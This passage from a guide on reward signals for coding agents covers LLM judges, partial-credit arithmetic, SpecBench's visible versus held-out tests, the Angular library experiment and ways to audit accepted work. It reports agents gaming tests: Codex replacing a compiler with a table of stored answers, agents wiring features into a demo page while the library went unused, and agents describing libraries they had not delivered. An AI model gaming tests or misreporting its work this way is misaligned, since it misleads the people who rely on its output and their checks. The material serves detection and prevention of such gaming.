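An LLM judge needs only the request and the code. In the web-app experiment by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed the blank-page problem by scoring each app from 0 to 10. The harness sampled eight apps for each of eight requests at every training step, so this judge added 64 model calls per step. The optional screenshot judge added another 64.

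The code judge's instructions set a score of −3, below the normal minimum of 0, for an app written as a plain web page instead of in React. Without this rule, the model could have avoided the required format and still earned a good score. Such rules are easy to add, but they stop only the evasions that a developer has thought of.

The screenshot judge receives the request and a picture of the page, but not the code. It can catch a blank page or overlapping text. Because it can't press buttons, a crop planner with a tidy form and no planning logic could look finished. The same weakness let the simulated robot hand appear to grasp an object.

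Yang and colleagues also tried having the screenshot judge identify the lines of code responsible for visual faults, so that those lines could be penalized. This could make training less stable. When the judge received the screenshot and the code together, the compile rate ended 23.6 percentage points below its peak. Reducing the weight of the line penalties to a fifth cut the drop to 10.8 points. The drop was 2 points when the judge scored the screenshot first and received the code in a separate call, compared with 5 points without any line penalties from this judge, so the penalties were not clearly worth adding.

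### Requiring every check or adding up points

A harness with two checks can require a program to pass both, or it can give points for each. Huang and colleagues required both in their Lean experiment, while Tan's Dafny experiment gave 0.1 points to a program that built but failed the other check. Partial credit can give a stub a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

Suppose a program earns 1 for passing both checks and c for only compiling. An honest attempt compiles with probability q and passes both checks with probability w. Its average reward is then w + c · (q − w). A stub that always compiles and always fails the second check earns c. The honest attempt does better on average if

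```
w > c · (1 − q) / (1 − c)
```

If 30% of honest attempts compile and the partial credit for compiling alone is 0.1, honest work earns a higher average reward than stubs once about 8% of honest attempts pass both checks. With a credit of 0.2, that threshold rises to 17.5%. When the credit exceeds the honest compile rate, here 0.3, stubs earn the higher average reward even if every honest program that compiles also works. If compiling alone earns nothing, honest work earns more on average whenever it has any chance of passing both checks.

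A weak model rarely earns a reward when it must pass both checks. The untrained model in the Lean experiment passed both on about 4% of the university-level problems, and the team sampled attempts in groups of four. If all those problems had been equally hard, about 85% of the groups would have contained no success, and the model would have learned nothing from them. Training still worked, perhaps partly because the training set included easier school problems.

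Yang and colleagues added their signals together, with a large penalty for a failed build. Suppose the penalty is 2 points, and a judge gives honest code 0.8 and a stub that always compiles 0.1. If 30% of honest attempts compile, honest attempts average 0.8 − 0.7 · 2 = −0.6, which is lower than the stub's score. If 95% compile, the average rises to 0.7. Honest work scores higher than the stub on average once more than 65% of attempts compile.

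With GRPO, the build penalty has no effect once all the attempts at a prompt compile, and the judge's score can then separate a working app from a skeleton. The risk of the model learning to write stubs is greatest early in training, when most real attempts still fail to compile. But a reward that favours stubs at first doesn't always produce them. Yang's team avoided them with the full set of signals, although with ordinary GRPO the compile rate stayed near zero for about 75 steps.

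### Visible tests and hidden combinations

Tests check what a program does, so they can reject `return 0` without anyone recognising it as a stub. They also take more work to prepare than a compile check. *SpecBench* has 30 tasks, ranging from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. It required more than 4,500 tests and a working reference program for each task.

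Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, and each one covers a single feature. The held-out tests combine those features. For a database, separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may ask for all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference program passes both sets.

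*SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the difference between an agent's pass rates on visible and held-out tests. All the agents could pass nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests, depending on how the harness chose which version to improve next.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks also combined features in difficult ways.

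The most extreme case involved a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through a real compiler already on the machine and recorded their outputs in a table of about 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler. The harness kept whichever version had the higher visible score:

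| Version | Lines of code | Visible tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% |
| Table of stored answers | 2,900 | 97% | 0% |

The agent supplied the shortcut, and the harness then selected it over a genuine compiler that partly worked. A developer who ran a few held-out tests before choosing would have kept the compiler.

Such exploits were rare. A much more common failure was what *SpecBench* calls "feature isolation", where each feature works but the program has no shared structure to connect them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. *SpecBench* does not regard this as deliberate. It resembles an ordinary programming mistake, which the agent had no reason to look for because the visible tests passed.

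The gap therefore measures how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, and gaming is only one possible cause. A model that can't design a large database will have a large gap even if it doesn't game the tests. The gap can also miss bad work, because a program that does nothing fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero, so a developer should look at the held-out score too.

### More tests and more attempts

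One response is to show the agent tests that combine features, which *SpecBench* tried without changing the held-out set. The gap shrank from 35 to 9 points for the SQL database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed for several other tasks. More tests can't supply an ability the agent lacks, but they seem to help when it could have done the work and had no signal that the work was missing.

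Letting the agent run longer also did not reliably close the gap between the visible and hidden scores, and in some settings later attempts widened it. An earlier study by the same team, reproduced in an appendix to the benchmark paper, measured this for GPU kernels. The visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it.

In about 74% of cases, the kernel became faster by the first measure without any gain by the second. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. Not all of this is necessarily gaming, because a real improvement to a kernel that accounts for very little of the total training time may not measurably reduce that total.

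The team also asked the models to review their own progress for signs of reward hacking. Without reviews, the reward-hacking rate on kernels was 78.5%. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps reduced it to 61.5%, but reviewing after 10% or 20% left it at about 80%. There is no obvious reason why only the middle frequency would work, so chance may explain part of the reduction. Reviewing after every improvement cut the rate to 59.1% on kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of programming-contest problems. Self-review is easy to add, but these results are too inconsistent for a developer to rely on it.

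### A library that passes because nothing uses it

An agent can also pass thorough tests by putting the working code in the wrong place. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a React data table in Angular, another web framework, with features such as sorting and resizable columns. The agents were to deliver a reusable library that other programmers could add to their own applications.

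The researchers used 222 tests to check the table's behaviour. The tests needed a page to click on, so they ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In some runs, the agent could run the tests and see the name and result of each, but not the test code, so it could keep working until they passed.

Each agent ran three times in each of three setups. In one, the agent had no access to the tests. In another, it could run them, but its instructions warned it to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third dropped that warning and some other guidance.

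| Setup | Agent's model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs that bypassed part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests and warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests and warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests, no warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
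| Tests, no warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without access to the tests, the agents wrote genuine but incomplete libraries. When they had access, their scores were almost perfect, but in seven of the twelve runs at least one feature worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demo page, and the library's own version was missing or unused. In one run the agent wrote no library at all, only a single file of 1,758 lines. The agent in the one run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it built a real library.

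In the invoice example, the equivalent would be to put the correct calculation into a sample web page and leave `totalUnpaid` as `return 0`. A test that reads the total from the page would pass, but the firm would discover the problem when it called the function from its own software.

Ma and colleagues confirmed the bypassing by emptying parts of the library and rerunning the tests. A GPT-5.5 version and a Claude version had both passed all 29 tests for resizing columns. After the researchers emptied the resizing code in both, the GPT-5.5 version still passed all 29, so its demo did not depend on the library for resizing. The Claude version failed 12 of the tests, which showed that its demo was using the library's resizing code.

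The researchers do not call this cheating, because the tests were accurate and a proper library would have passed them. It is specification gaming whether or not the agents understood what they were doing, and the evidence on that is mixed. One planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it knew it was aiming at the tests. But several agents ended by describing complete libraries they had not delivered, perhaps without noticing the difference.

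The harness could supply its own demo page that imports the library. This would be better than removing the tests, which helped the agents get many more behaviours right. The researchers did this to score the runs that had no tests, but they had to write a separate adapter for each library because the agents had chosen different designs. A developer could avoid that work by specifying in advance how other programs will call the library.

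With only two agents and one task, the experiment can't show how common the problem is. The setups also differed in several instructions, so the warning alone may not explain the difference in Claude's results.

### A compiler that accepts too much

Nicholas Carlini's C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Rust, shows how far a good test suite can take a project. According to *SpecBench*, the compiler has 186,000 lines and passes the whole GCC "torture" suite, more than 900 difficult C programs that developers use to test production compilers. Nobody had adapted the compiler to the benchmark, so the benchmark's tests could serve as an outside check.

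This compiler passed 97.8% of the tests that agents on this task normally see and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for agents working on the same task was 55 points. The compiler correctly handled more than 97% of the valid programs that combined several features.

Most of the compiler's failures involved programs that it should have rejected. It accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, and a program that declared the same variable twice. The torture suite checks that valid programs run correctly, so the compiler could accept invalid ones without losing marks. If a harness used this compiler as its only check on an agent's work, even some invalid programs would pass.

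The 83.3% pass rate probably overstates how well the compiler does on unseen tests. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the same suite that guided its development. If it passed all 150, it passed only about 99 of the other 149, or 66%. Those 149 include 61 tests with invalid programs, where it did worst. The compiler is still a large working program, and the tests plainly helped to produce the behaviour they covered.

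### How often an LLM judge is wrong

A judge's recall is the share of correct work it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong work it rejects. Huang and colleagues measured both for their Lean translations. They tested each judge's recall on correct translations from existing collections, and its specificity on versions of the statements that a language model had spoiled by adding, removing or changing a condition or conclusion.

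| Judge | School problems: recall | School problems: specificity | University problems: recall | University problems: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.29% | 92.22% | 78.59% | 79.68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.52% | 98.57% | 76.82% | 93.53% |
| GPT-4o | 84.22% | 97.95% | 72.51% | 90.84% |

All three were less reliable on the university problems, where a developer would most want help. They also rejected more than a fifth of the correct translations there, so some correct work would receive no reward in training.

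The likelihood that an accepted translation is correct depends on how many of the submitted translations are correct. If only one in ten compiling translations of university problems is correct, about 30% of those Qwen accepts will be correct, compared with about 57% of those DeepSeek-V3 accepts. If half are correct, the figures rise to about 79% and 92%. A judge is therefore least useful as a filter when the model producing the translations is weak and most of its work is wrong.

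Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Qwen rejects a wrong translation of a university problem 79.68% of the time. If eight wrong translations each have this chance of rejection, independently of one another, the probability that it rejects all eight is

```
0.7968⁸ ≈ 0.1625
```

At least one of eight wrong translations gets through about 84% of the time. For school problems, where the specificity is 92.22%, the judge rejects all eight about 52% of the time. Huang and colleagues give the same two rejection probabilities as the specificity with eight attempts. A harness that retries until the judge approves would accept a lot of wrong work, even if the agent never learned anything about the judge.

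The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If all eight attempts leave out the same condition, a judge that notices the omission once will probably notice it again, so repeated attempts do less harm than calculated. But an agent that reads the judge's comments can look for a version the judge won't object to, and training can make such versions more common. Both could do more harm than independent attempts.

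The team avoided this problem in its evaluation by using only the compiler to choose among attempts. The judge saw only the first translation that compiled, and its verdict was final. This misses some correct translations among the later attempts, but the judge has only one chance per problem to make a mistake.

To see whether training had exploited the judge, the team also reviewed translations by hand, using 100 samples from each of two models. For the model trained with the compiler and judge, people accepted 38.8% of the compiling translations, while the Qwen judge accepted 50.4%. For an older model, people accepted 25.0% and Qwen 37.4%. Qwen's acceptance rate was about 12 percentage points too high for both models, so it still ranked them correctly. The researchers conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking.

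That comparison is reassuring but incomplete, because the main training runs used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, whereas the manual review tested Qwen. If the model had learned to exploit a weakness that only DeepSeek-V3 has, Qwen might have rejected those translations, and the comparison would have missed the problem. People also rated the trained model's translations more highly than the older model's, which is stronger evidence.

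A judge's specificity figure applies only to the kind of wrong work used to measure it, which here was statements with small deliberate changes. A developer could not have used it to predict that the judge would accept most of the copied English sentences in the judge-only run. Developers should therefore measure the judge again during training, on the model's recent outputs.

LLM judges can also look for gaming after the work is finished. According to *SpecBench*, *EvilGenie*, a 2025 benchmark that gives agents opportunities to manipulate tests, found LLM judges better than held-out tests at detecting reward hacking. Judges may do better because they can read the code and recognise a stored answer that no test exposes. But *SpecBench* also cites a 2026 collection of 517 agent runs with 54 kinds of exploit, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63%. Using a judge alongside held-out tests makes sense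 because the two can miss different things.

### Finding the gap in accepted work

A developer can estimate how much bad work gets through by checking a random sample of the work that the harness accepted. If 5% of the accepted work consists of stubs, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Extra samples from difficult tasks and from work accepted after several failed attempts are also worth taking, because stubs are more likely there. The developer should keep those results separate, because they would distort an estimate for all accepted work.

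The next step is to run held-out checks on the sample. These should combine features that the visible tests cover separately and include both valid and invalid input. For the invoice function, a check might use a mix of paid and unpaid invoices, a large number of invoices, and an invoice with no amount. Someone who knows the business should also read part of the sample, since the developer may not have thought to test for partial payments.

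Next, a script can search for obvious signs of stubs, such as `todo!()`, functions that return a constant, empty error handlers, skipped tests and files excluded from the build. Some of these will be legitimate, so a person has to review the results. The script won't find a library that looks as if it works but that nothing uses. To catch that, the developer can follow Ma and colleagues by replacing an important function with an empty one, or with `return 0`, and rerunning the tests. If they all still pass, either the program doesn't use the function or the tests don't check what it does. Reading the code that calls it should show which.

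Complete records make gaming easier to detect. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes a course in which students used coding agents to try to reach 100,000 lines of code. Some had the agents produce filler that compiled and passed the agents' own tests, so those tests did not expose it. Without the filler, the total fell from 781,000 lines to about 380,000, and only one project still reached the target. Every case was visible in the saved commits and agent sessions, and the filler was openly mentioned in some commit messages.

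Finally, the developer should track the acceptance rate and the results of the sample separately over time. In this invented example, a harness receives the same number of similar tasks each week, and the developer checks 60 accepted pieces of work:

| Week | Accepted, per 100 tasks | Sample that works | Estimated working results, per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 of 60 (75%) | 38 |
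| 2 | 60 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 42 |
| 3 | 75 | 32 of 60 (53%) | 40 |
| 4 | 90 | 20 of 60 (33%) | 30 |

The harness appears to improve every week in the second column, but the last column suggests that it stopped improving after the second week and was doing worse by the fourth. Each percentage from a sample of 60 has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the small difference between weeks two and three could easily be chance, but the fall from 75% to 33% is too large to be.

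The sample should also include some rejected work. A judge with a recall of 78% rejects more than a fifth of the correct answers, and a developer who looks only at accepted work won't see them. The developer may then think the agent needs more attempts, when the problem is the harness's judge.

A developer should not show the agent the results of the held-out checks or use them in its reward, because the agent could then learn to pass those checks too. Even if she uses the results only to choose between versions of a harness, she will gradually favour versions that happen to do well on those particular tests. She can detect this by keeping a second set of checks in reserve and replacing the first from time to time.
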